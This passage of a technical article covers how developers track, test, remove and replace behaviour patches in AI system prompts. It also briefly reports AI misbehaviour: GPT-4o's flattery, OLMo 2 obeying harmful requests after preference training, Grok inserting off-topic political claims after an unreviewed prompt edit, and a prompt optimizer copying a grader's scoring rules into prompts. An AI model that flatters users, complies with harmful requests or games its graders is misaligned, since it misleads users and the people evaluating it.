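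A staged release can reveal some of these failures before they reach everyone. The developer gives the patch to a small share of users, checks for problems and then widens the release. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day and 1% of them use the patched prompt. If the patch raises the rate of a serious failure from one in 10,000 conversations to five in 10,000, that group will have about 35 failures in a week instead of seven. A trial period also gives slow problems time to appear.

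The comparison is most informative if the developer chooses at random which users get the patch and keeps the old version running for the rest. Other changes then affect both groups equally, so the developer won't mistake complaints about them for an effect of the patch. If two patches are tested at once, assigning them independently creates all four combinations and lets the developer see whether the patches interact. A staged release still exposes some people to any failure, so rules about self-harm or medicine still need testing beforehand. It also depends on a good measure of failure, and user ratings were not a good measure of GPT-4o's flattery.

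Experts can notice a change that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o seemed slightly off to them. But a few people's impressions don't show how common a problem is, and testers who know which version is new may see what they expect. The developer can check an impression by showing testers pairs of answers without revealing which version wrote which. If the versions are equally good, a tester's choices should split about evenly, so the coin-toss calculation applies here too. With 100 independent pairs and no ties, a tester would have to prefer the same version at least 61 times for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If the problem is real, the developer can add the conversations that revealed it to the fixed test set.

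## Recording each patch with its reason, scope and test

A saved test case is more useful if a developer can look up which patch it belongs to and what that patch was supposed to do. A patch register records this information for every patch, in a spreadsheet or a file stored next to the prompt. Dingler similarly recommends giving each whole prompt an owner, a change history and a stated target model.

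### One entry, filled in

The table lists nine useful fields and fills them in from public facts for OpenAI's instruction against goblins.

| Field | What to record | The goblin instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | What went wrong, and who noticed | Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed its liking for goblin metaphors |
| Failing examples | Conversations that show the failure | OpenAI published a few; whether it saved a test set is unknown |
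| Intended scope | Where the patch should apply, and similar situations where it should not | As written, any Codex answer in which creatures are irrelevant; whether OpenAI meant to cover every animal is unknown |
| Place of the fix | Prompt, training data, reward signal, filter or specification | Codex's prompt, where the line appears twice; OpenAI made separate fixes in training |
| Target model | The versions that need the patch | GPT-5.5 |
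| Owner | Who decides whether to change it | Unknown |
| Test | Cases to rerun, and the result that counts as a pass | Unknown |
| Measured effect | Failure rates with and without the patch | Unknown |
| Known dependencies | Other patches or products that rely on it, or that it relies on | Unknown; the fixes in training may make it unnecessary for later models |

Most of the known facts come from OpenAI. The file containing Codex's prompts also shows which model the line about goblins targets. According to Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article, the prompts for earlier models lack the line. OpenAI may well have the missing information internally.

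Outsiders could measure the instruction's effect themselves, because OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. Anyone can send the same requests with and without the instruction and count the mentions of creatures in the replies. The command deletes every line of the prompt that contains the word "goblins", so it would also remove any other instruction on those lines.

A good test for this patch would check cases both inside and outside its scope. For example, it might require that at most one in 200 answers to ordinary programming questions mentions an irrelevant creature, and that at least 95% of answers to someone building a pigeon-racing app still mention pigeons when needed. Dingler recommends pass rates like these because a model's answers vary and nobody can specify every correct one in advance.

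### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules are a way to add thousands of corrections to an expert system without losing track of the old ones. Paul Compton and colleagues developed the method after struggling to maintain Garvan ES1, a system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces it to Compton and Jansen's 1990 argument that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that each justification fits the case in front of them. The expert therefore only has to say what makes a new case different from an old one.

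1. The system begins with a default rule that always applies.
2. To classify a case, it tries the exceptions attached to the default rule, in order, and moves to the first one whose condition is true. It then tries that rule's exceptions, and continues until none of them applies. The last rule it reached gives the conclusion.
3. If the conclusion is wrong, an expert attaches a new exception to the rule that produced it, after any exceptions already there.
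4. The new condition must be true of the new case and false of the case stored with the rule that went wrong.
5. The system stores the new case with the new exception. Compton and Jansen call it a cornerstone case.

In the strict version of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule. Here is an invented example with three rules for sorting customer-support tickets.

| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Category | Stored ticket |
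|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | Always true | Other | – |
| A | Default | Mentions a charge | Billing | "Why is there a second charge on my card?" |
| B | A | Asks for money back | Refunds | "I want my money back for May's charge." |
| C | B | Reports an error message | Technical | "I tried to get my money back for a charge, but the form shows an error." |

When the ticket about May's charge arrived, only rule A existed, so the system filed it under billing. The expert added rule B as an exception with the condition "asks for money back", which is true of this ticket but not of the one stored with A. "Mentions a charge" would not have worked because it is true of both tickets. Rule B later sent the ticket about the form to refunds, so the expert attached C to B.

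Every stored ticket still gets the right category, because a new exception can change only tickets that used to end at the rule it corrects. The only stored ticket that ended there is the one stored with that rule, and the exception's condition must be false for that ticket.

Tickets that nobody stored have no such protection. If a customer writes "I want my money back for this charge because the app only shows error messages", the ticket belongs under refunds and used to go there, but rule C now sends it to technical support. The method can also make the expert repeat work. A ticket about an error message at login doesn't mention a charge, so it never reaches C, and the expert has to write another rule about error messages under the default.

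The method worked at a large scale. *Paul Compton's home page* describes the first such system in clinical use, which had 2,000 rules. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* mentions a pathology laboratory that built more than 16,000 rules, over twice as many as XCON had when its engineers were struggling to change it. Pathologists wrote the rules as a small addition to their normal work. Compton says changes should not get harder to make as a system grows. This is an inventor's own account, but if it is right, thousands of patches can accumulate without making later changes much harder, provided that each patch affects only a few cases.

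### What a language model takes away

The guarantee depends on the program ignoring every rule it doesn't reach, but a language model reads all the rules together. If a developer puts A, B and C in a prompt, the line about error messages may change how the model files an ordinary refund request, even though that line's condition is false. The model may also evaluate a condition differently from the developer, or differently from one run to the next.

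The stored cases are still useful, but the developer has to rerun all of them after each change instead of comparing the new case with a single old one. With 100 patches, two cases per patch and ten answers per case, each rerun takes 2,000 answers. A test of this size will usually show that a patch has stopped working, but not that its failure rate has risen slightly.

Developers can also keep stating scope by contrast. For each patch, they can store one case that it should change and a similar one that it should not. The second kind of case may also help in training, because harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones were the most effective at stopping refusals from spreading in experiments by Xue and colleagues.

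Another option is to apply the rules outside the model. Compton describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper to correct another system, such as a program that looks for duplicate invoices. The program's conclusion stands unless a rule overrides it. This could work for a model that sorts tickets, as long as ordinary software can check the rules' conditions. It is much harder for open-ended answers, and a new model may change the conclusions that the rules were written to correct.

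### Limiting where a patch applies

Researchers have also tried to build conditions into the model. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote patches such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" for a model that judged whether reviews were positive. One part of the system estimated the probability *g* that a patch's condition was true of a review. Another predicted the answer using the information in the patch. The system then combined this prediction with the original one:

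$$P_{\text{patched}} = g \times P_{\text{with patch}} + (1-g) \times P_{\text{original}}$$

In an invented example, the original model assigns the review "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% probability of being positive. The patch alone would raise this to 95%, and *g* is 0.9, so the combined probability is 88.5%. For a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant, *g* might be 0.02. If the patch alone would raise the probability from 5% to 60%, the combined probability would be about 6%.

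When there were several patches, the system used only the one whose condition fitted best. Murty and colleagues tested it on restaurant reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse, with patches specifying which opinion should decide the label. The system gave the specified label 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the original model and 55.7% when the researchers put the patch in the original model's input. In a set of artificial examples, putting the patch in the input changed 36% of the predictions it should have left alone, while the system with the separate condition changed none of them.

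Current models follow written instructions far better than the one in this experiment, so the percentages are of historical interest. The design also suits an assistant poorly, because an assistant often needs several rules in the same answer. But it shows that a developer can measure whether a patch's condition is true separately from what the patch does when it is.

A simpler way to limit a patch's scope is to give each model version its own prompt, as OpenAI does in Codex. The goblin instruction then reaches only GPT-5.5 and goes out of use when that model does. However, a rule that several models need has to be copied into each of their prompts.

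In *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, Google engineer Mahesh (2026) recommends assembling prompts from separate files to avoid this. Several agents can share one file of safety rules, and a program builds each agent's full prompt. The program can include some paragraphs conditionally. For example, it can add a paragraph that lets an agent recommend repairs only if the allow_remediation setting is on. The build stops if a file is missing, a variable has no value or two files include each other. An automatic check also rebuilds the prompt and compares it with the stored copy, so nobody can edit the copy without changing its source.

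Having the software leave a rule out of the prompt when it doesn't apply restores part of what ripple-down rules offered, because the rule then cannot influence the answer. This works for conditions that software can check, such as the model version or the product, but not for "when the user seems upset". Mahesh also suggests letting agents load task-specific instructions only when needed, but the agent may load the wrong file or none. The build checks don't test how the model behaves, and Mahesh gives no measurements of whether modular prompts fail less often.

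Mahesh would let an agent draft a new instruction file after handling an unfamiliar incident, with a person reviewing the draft. That would make patches even easier to add, so the reviewer should ask for a scope and a test as well as the text.

### Configuration rules, and the Grok edit of May 2025

Sculley and colleagues list six principles for the settings of a machine-learning system, and all of them have a use in prompts.

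| Principle | Use in a prompt |
|---|---|
| A new configuration should be easy to write as a small change to the old one | Change one rule at a time instead of rewriting the prompt |
| Manual errors and omissions should be hard to make | Reject a patch if its register entry lacks a scope, an owner or a test |
| The difference between two models' configurations should be easy to see | Show the full text that each model receives side by side |
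| Software should verify basic facts | Check that every rule has an entry and a target model still in use, and look for conflicts |
| Unused or redundant settings should be detectable | Search for repeated rules, and run ablations on the others |
| Every change should go through code review and into a repository | Review the rules and also the code that selects them |

Detecting unused settings is the hardest of these to apply to prompts, because only an experiment can show that a line has no effect.

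Skipping review can cause harm, as it did at xAI in May 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that someone changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. The replies appeared to have stopped by Thursday. xAI said that an employee had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's code review. In February, xAI had blamed another employee for an unapproved instruction to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

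xAI did not explain what the May edit was for, so it may not have been a behavior patch. It does look like a failure of scope. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, concluded that someone had written in a fixed response and that it was appearing much more often than intended. A register that required an incident and a scope would have raised questions about the edit, but only if xAI's software had refused changes without an entry.

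xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could review every change, and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It kept the promise to publish at least in part. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies that November, xAI's collection included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Grok account on X. Anthropic was the only other company that published prompts for its main assistant.

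But the published history lacked one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Less is known about the promised reviews. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had introduced.

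A register can go wrong in the same way as xAI's published history if it describes the prompt developers think they are using rather than the one the model receives. Dingler recommends logging the full text sent to the model on every call, which would also reveal old instructions that other code had switched back on.

### Tracing a patch in the training data

Developers can't search a model's weights for a training example the way they can search a prompt for a line. The simplest precaution is to label each example, when adding it, with its patch and the person or model that wrote it. The team can then train a model without a patch's examples and compare it with one trained on them. Such labels might also have helped OpenAI find the examples in GPT-5.5's training data that an earlier model had written under the Nerdy personality.

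Labels of this kind were very useful in one experiment. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how training on preference data caused OLMo 2, an open model, to obey some harmful requests that it had previously refused. The model obeyed when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers calculated how the model's internal activity differed between obeying and refusing, then looked for preference pairs whose two answers differed in a similar way.

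They retrained the model after three different changes to the 378,000 pairs:

- Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs cut the harmful behavior by 63%.
- Reversing which answer was preferred in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
- Removing the data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers cut it by 84%.

The researchers used their search method to choose the four, but the last change was possible only because the dataset recorded which model had written each answer.

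Other behaviors have no such identifiable source. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried several ways of finding the training examples behind seven habits of a newer OLMo model, including using bold text and telling users their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples ranked most likely to be responsible generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use less of it. Training only on programming problems also produced most of the habits, so Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant. They used a scaled-down version of the usual training, and the result may differ in a full run.

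The same researchers then created a problem with a known source by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the risky examples by their labels cut the rate to zero, as did removing the 6,000 examples that another language model found most suspicious. A widely used method based on gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's weights, cut it only to 12.2%, while random removal cut it to 13.9%.

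Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model writes its own training answers as it learns. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering a nonsense word with a particular code, then tested whether gradient methods could find the rewarded answers. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, did at least as well as the best method. Results for individual answers could change when the same model generated a new set. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. Nautiyal could remove the rewarded answers because the experiment had recorded which ones received the extra reward.

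Developers may also be able to catch some problems before training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports predicting which behaviors a preference dataset would strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect). If much of the data slightly encourages a behavior, though, developers may find it easier to predict that behavior than to identify which examples to remove.

### Measuring the debt

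Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict measure, and warn that a team's current speed doesn't prove its debt is low. They suggest asking how precisely the team can measure the effect of a change, whether improving one part makes others worse, and how quickly new members can learn the system. With a patch register, a team can answer such questions with numbers.

| Possible sign of debt | Why it might matter | Evidence so far |
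|---|---|---|
| Share of rules without a test | Nobody would notice if a rule stopped working | Plausible, but not shown to predict failures |
| Share of rules without an owner or a known reason | Developers may be afraid to change them | Examples only |
| Share of rules written for a retired model | The current model may overcorrect | Companies report such problems, but have not tested the share as a predictor |
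| Conflicts and repeated rules per prompt | Each change takes more work | Researchers have counted them, but not shown how much harm they do |
| Share of stored cases that a patch breaks | Patches are interfering with one another | Researchers have tested this measure mainly on new models, not on patches |
| Hours needed to make and test a change | This is the interest itself | Direct, but also depends on the staff and the difficulty of the problem |

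The share of broken cases is the best supported of these measures, because it is a negative flip rate and counts actual regressions. The first four are only warning signs. To validate them, researchers could record them for many prompts, then check over the following months whether prompts with worse figures had more regressions or took longer to change than others of similar length. Until then, a team should be careful about setting targets, because it could quickly cut the share of rules without a test to zero by writing tests that never fail.

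## Removing, merging and relocating patches

Once a team knows why a patch exists and can test it, the team can decide whether to keep it. Some old, narrow patches are worth keeping, and the team can get rid of the others in several ways.

### Which patches are debt

A long list of rules can be an asset. Case law grows much as a patched prompt does. A court settles one dispute, later courts follow its decision in similar ones, and over time the decisions cover situations that no legislature thought of. A developer could argue that a prompt full of odd exceptions likewise records what the team learned from real failures, and that tidying it up would lose that knowledge.

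The argument is strongest for facts that a model can't work out for itself. Anthropic advises developers to keep Claude Code's instruction files short but to spend most of the space on "gotchas", such as a project keeping all its type definitions in one file. The argument is weaker for rules that correct a model's habits, because the next model may not have those habits. A court judgment also records its facts and reasons, so a later court can tell whether a new dispute is similar enough, but many patches have no recorded reason.

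A rule is therefore debt to the extent that keeping it costs more than it prevents.

Suppose an assistant handles 50 million requests a day, and one rule in its prompt is 60 tokens long. Developers pay for every token of a system prompt on every call, as AWS's *AGENTCOST02-BP02 Cost optimize token consumption through efficient prompt engineering* notes. At $0.30 per million tokens, the daily cost in dollars is

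$$60 \times 50{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.30}{1{,}000{,}000} = 900$$

The rule may have other costs that are just as large. According to the software company Elastic, an agent's cost depends more on the number of model calls than on the length of its system prompt, and a rule such as "check your answer before finishing" can add calls. The other figures in this table are invented too.

| Cost of keeping the rule | Assumption | Dollars a day |
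|---|---|---|
| Reading it | 60 tokens in every request | 900 |
| Extra work | One more call of 10,000 tokens in 0.5% of requests | 750 |
| Testing | 2,000 test answers a day at 5 cents each | 100 |
| Interference | It spoils one answer in 200,000, at $1 each | 250 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

Let *C* be this total, *N* the number of requests a day, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the failure rates without and with the rule, and *S* the harm one failure does. The rule is debt when

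$$C > N (p_0 - p_1) S$$

If the rule prevents one failure per million requests, or 50 a day, it is worth keeping when each failure would do at least $40 of harm. An irrelevant mention of a goblin does much less harm than that, but a wrong medicine dose may do much more. If a new model would fail only once in 100 million requests without the rule, each failure would have to do at least $4,000 of harm to justify keeping the rule, so it may have become debt even though nobody edited it.

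Developers can't measure most of these quantities precisely, but rough estimates are often enough because some failures do thousands of times as much harm as others.

### Deleting lines

A careful deletion takes four steps:

1. Look up the line's purpose and run its stored test cases without it.
2. Run an ablation of the line on a broader set of cases.
3. Release the shorter prompt to a small share of users first.
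4. Keep the test cases and the register entry, so that the team notices if the failure returns and still knows how to fix it.

Removing a patch can improve a product. For example, Anthropic removed a length limit from Claude Code after an ablation linked the limit to lower coding quality.

*Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, The AI Corner newsletter's account of an interview with Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, describes a more drastic method. The team deletes the whole prompt, runs the product without it, and sees where the model fails. It adds back only the lines that fix those failures, and repeats the process with each new model. Because every copy of a duplicated instruction is removed at once, no remaining copy can mask the effect of removing it. But the method finds only failures common enough for someone to notice.

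Other developers have shortened their prompts by automating the cuts or compressing the wording. *I cut a production prompt by 28%* (Galarza, 2026) reports on 65 rounds of automatic editing. Mantel Group, a consultancy, dropped articles and hedges from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions and replaced some clauses with arrows.

| Who cut | What they cut | Reduction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
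| Anthropic | Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models | Over 80% | No measurable loss on coding evaluations |
| Galarza | A production agent's prompt | 28% | Quality fell by less than two points |
| Mantel Group | Wording of a prompt and tool descriptions | About 35% of input tokens | Quality flat, response time down about 22% |

Only Anthropic's cut shows that many rules had become unnecessary. Galarza's software could change only a file of example data, according to the full post, *Shrinking a Production Prompt by 28% With Autonomous Optimization* (2026). It tried to reduce the number of lines in the file, while a test on 166 categories of input checked for any loss of quality. Mantel Group kept the rules and shortened the sentences. This saves tokens, but the rules can still conflict and will be harder for people to read.

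Automatic cutting can also reduce quality gradually. If each round is allowed to lower the score by 0.05 points, 65 rounds can lower it by more than three points. To prevent this, a team can compare every version with the original prompt.

A team can also rewrite the whole document, as OpenAI recommends for a move to GPT-5.5. A rewrite can fix a poor structure that single deletions would leave in place. However, it changes dozens of rules at once, so if something breaks, the team will struggle to tell which change caused it.

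Scheduled expiry gives each patch a date or model version at which someone must justify it again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for example, tells developers to revisit lines such as "be concise" when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more concise by default. A patch that supplies a recent fact becomes unnecessary once a newer model knows that fact. Willison noticed that Anthropic had dropped language about who was president from its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, because that model's reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. Expiry should trigger a test rather than automatic deletion, since a dangerous failure may still be possible after the date.

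### When no safe test exists

Some failures are so rare and severe that no test can show a rule against them is unnecessary. If the rule that costs $2,000 a day prevents a failure that does $1 million of harm, it pays for itself by preventing one such failure every 500 days, or one per 25 billion requests. To be 95% confident that the failure would be rarer than that without the rule, a team would have to run about 75 billion requests without it and see no failure. That is more than four years of the product's entire traffic, and any failure during the test would harm real people.

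The team can test the model without a rule on past incidents and on conversations that experts design to provoke the failure it was meant to prevent. If the model fails, the rule is still needed. If it passes, the result covers only those conversations, and the team still can't quantify the risk in ordinary use. The decision then depends on how severe the failure would be and how much of a burden it is to keep the rule.

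A stronger safeguard can sometimes justify deleting such a rule. For example, if an agent's software blocks file deletion until the user confirms, the prompt no longer needs to be the main protection against unwanted deletions. A programmer can test the software directly, without waiting for the model to make a rare mistake. Rules about suicide or medicines are harder to replace this way, because no simple program can recognize every dangerous answer. A team that keeps one of these rules without a conclusive test should record that in the register, so that nobody later mistakes the missing test for an oversight.

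### Merging rules

To merge duplicates, a developer collects all the copies of a rule, compares their scope, and writes one version. The developer then puts it where the model needs it and reruns the stored cases for every copy. Anthropic did something like this in Claude Code, whose main prompt repeated instructions from the descriptions of individual tools. It deleted the repeats from the main prompt and kept the instructions in the tool descriptions.

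Merging can fail if the copies were not true duplicates. For example, one of three similar rules about reading files may contain an exception the other two lack. The repetition may also have been useful. Anthropic says its earlier models sometimes needed it and could be more likely to follow instructions near the end of their context, so a product that also runs on an older model may need to keep the copies for that model.

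A developer can also replace several specific rules with one general rule. Anthropic found that Claude Code's system prompt, skills and user requests sometimes conflicted, so that a single request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but only after more reasoning. Anthropic replaced its limits on comments with a general rule to match the surrounding code, which covers both files that need long comments and files that need none.

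Before replacing rules this way, the developer should write down what they have in common and why they exist. Knowing the reason helps the model handle cases that none of the old rules covered. The developer can then test the new rule on the cases the old rules covered and on some new ones.

A general rule leaves more to the model's judgment, so a weaker model may apply it badly. Compliance is also harder to grade, because a program can count the lines in a comment but can't easily check whether the comment suits the surrounding code. Anthropic still accepts tight constraints in "highly important areas".

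### Moving a rule out of the prompt

Developers can move some rules into software. Claude Code's to-do tool accepts only three values for a task's status: pending, in progress and completed. The model can infer from these values how to use the tool, so the prompt needs fewer examples. Anthropic also moved its instructions for code review and checking work into skills. This saves tokens on other tasks but relies on the agent to load the skills.

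A more lasting remedy is to repair the cause in training, as OpenAI tried to do by removing the reward signal behind the goblins. The developer then has to test the new model without the corresponding prompt line and delete the line. Otherwise, the company keeps maintaining the patch after doing the work to replace it. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompts before and after a new model was released and found 26 lines removed and seven added. Some of the removed lines were hot fixes that Anthropic seemed to have trained into the model.

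Developers can also train a rule into the weights without finding the cause of the failure. In context distillation, a "teacher" model answers with the prompt, and a "student" model learns to answer the same way without it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use a version in which the student learns from its own answers:

1. The student answers a question without seeing the prompt.
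2. The teacher, which does see the prompt, reads the student's answer and calculates at each point how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

For a question *x*, a prompt *c* and a student's answer *y*, training reduces the average over all tokens *t* of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

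where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the student has a 5% chance of writing "goblin" next, while a teacher that has read a rule against goblins has a 0.1% chance. Training then lowers the student's chance.

Distillation worked well on small models. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% without a task-specific prompt, 72.2% with one, and 76.7% after distillation, when it no longer had the prompt. Two other models also did better after distillation than with the prompt, so the training probably taught them more than the prompt's contents. But these prompts were meant to improve task accuracy, so the results don't show how well distillation would suppress an unwanted behavior.

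Distilling the 60-token rule into the model's weights would save the $900 a day spent on reading it, but it can hide the debt instead of removing it. The model still has the behavior, including any interference with other behavior. If two rules in the prompt contradicted each other, the student learns the teacher's way of handling the contradiction. Nobody can read the rule in the weights, and changing it takes more training instead of a text edit. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that existing distillation methods need a separate training run for each new context. Distillation therefore lowers the interest on the debt but raises the principal, which may be a good trade for a well-tested rule that will rarely change.

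The old prompt can also become harmful after distillation. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints into models in 14 setups, then put the same text back in the trained models' context. Accuracy fell in eight setups, and the models often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. A developer who restores an old line to fix a misbehaving distilled model might therefore make things worse, as might a customer whose own prompt still contains the same rule.

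Wang and colleagues also trained the model to answer the same way with and without the prompt. In 12 of the 14 setups, fewer correct answers then turned wrong when the prompt was restored. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. Developers who distill a rule should test the model with and without the prompt.

### Generating prompts from tests

Breunig thinks developers should stop writing prompts by hand for products meant to last. He recommends specifying the behavior with tests and letting software search for a prompt that passes them. A team could then evaluate a new model in hours instead of weeks.

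DSPy is a programming framework for this purpose. According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), developers write a program made of modules with defined inputs and outputs, and DSPy turns it into optimized prompts. For Breunig's ticket sorter, the input would be a ticket and the output one of five categories. The developer would supply some correctly sorted tickets and a score, such as the share of tickets the model sorts correctly. The prompt would contain a line about refunds only if DSPy's search added one.

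GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a search method that works with DSPy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe how it works:

1. It divides the examples into learning cases and selection cases, and starts with a simple prompt.
2. It runs a prompt on a few learning cases and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and written feedback on the result.
3. A language model reads these records, diagnoses the mistakes and rewrites the prompt.
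4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few cases. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to a pool and tests it on all the selection cases.
5. It picks another prompt from the pool and repeats the process until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection cases.

GEPA keeps prompts that do best on at least one selection case, unless another prompt makes them redundant. It chooses which of these to build on at random, favoring those that lead on more cases. A prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good with refunds can therefore still contribute. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this approach averaged 61.3%, compared with 54.9% when the search always built on the prompt with the best average so far.

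Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while an older optimizer, MIPROv2, reached 58.7%. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for a form of reinforcement learning that used about six times as many runs.

Two further experiments in the paper show how prompt text can interact. GEPA can merge prompts from separate lines of development, which improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5 points. Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search to find harmless-looking additions that would hurt a model. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its answers with the placeholder from a formatting rule instead of a number. Ordinary additions will rarely do so much damage, since this search was designed to find a bad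 case.

Newer comparisons make GEPA's advantage look smaller. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a much simpler method, where a model sees a few random examples, writes a prompt, and keeps it if it scores better than the best so far. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this method matched GEPA's average over the same six tasks with 55% fewer runs and at 32% lower cost. GEPA still did better on some tasks that need more reasoning, such as questions that require combining several documents, where it led by six points.

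Stronger models often gain less from better prompts. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) mostly found no significant improvement on recent reasoning models. They conclude that a better prompt can fix formatting errors and misread instructions but can't supply missing knowledge. GEPA did, however, improve GPT-6's financial analysis. Yang and Li put the gain at 0.14, although the reported scores, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.19. They attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 to GEPA inferring the scoring rules from the grader's feedback and adding them to the prompt.

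*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on some tasks. GEPA raised the scores of two recent open models on mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4% and from 85.2% to 90.8%, but it did not improve either model's score on questions about several documents.

A search can also overfit by picking a prompt that suits the selection cases by luck. If it tries *k* prompts that are really no better than the original on *n* cases, the best will appear to be better by roughly

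$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where σ is how much the difference in score varies from case to case. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' runs, with nine prompts, 100 cases and a σ of 18.1 points, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points, and it scored 0.8 points below the original on new questions. Very small training sets make this worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA developed from 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%.

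*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an overfitted prompt. The team used GEPA to optimize the two prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score rose by 0.202 on the selection cases but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Scores improved on 287 of those tasks and fell on 147, though some of these changes were probably noise in the grading.

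The two prompts had grown from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the new text was an answer key to the training questions. The key did not help, since the gain on those questions was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The search added more instructions marked "CRITICAL" as it continued, much as human developers do, but GEPA rejected those longer versions.

When Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key and kept only the general rules, such as one citation per claim, the prompt produced about 57% of the improvement on a sample of 100 tasks. Neither that gain nor the remaining difference was statistically significant in so small a sample. The experiment still suggests a useful way to combine the two approaches, with software searching for rules and a person keeping the ones that make sense.

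Generated prompts may also fit one model too closely, though Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts didn't reliably transfer to other models and often ended up about twice as long as the original. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten prompts did better on both of the paper's tests. A team can rerun the search for each new model, as Breunig recommends, if its own tests are still good.

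Generating prompts therefore moves much of the maintenance from the prompt to the tests. Developers don't have to remember why a sentence is there if the software can write a new prompt, but they do have to keep the test cases accurate and varied. The search can also drop any behavior that no test measures. If the tests cover only the sorting of tickets, for example, a rewrite could remove a rule about customers who mention suicide without lowering the score. Developers can avoid this by keeping such rules in a separate part of the prompt that the optimizer can't edit.
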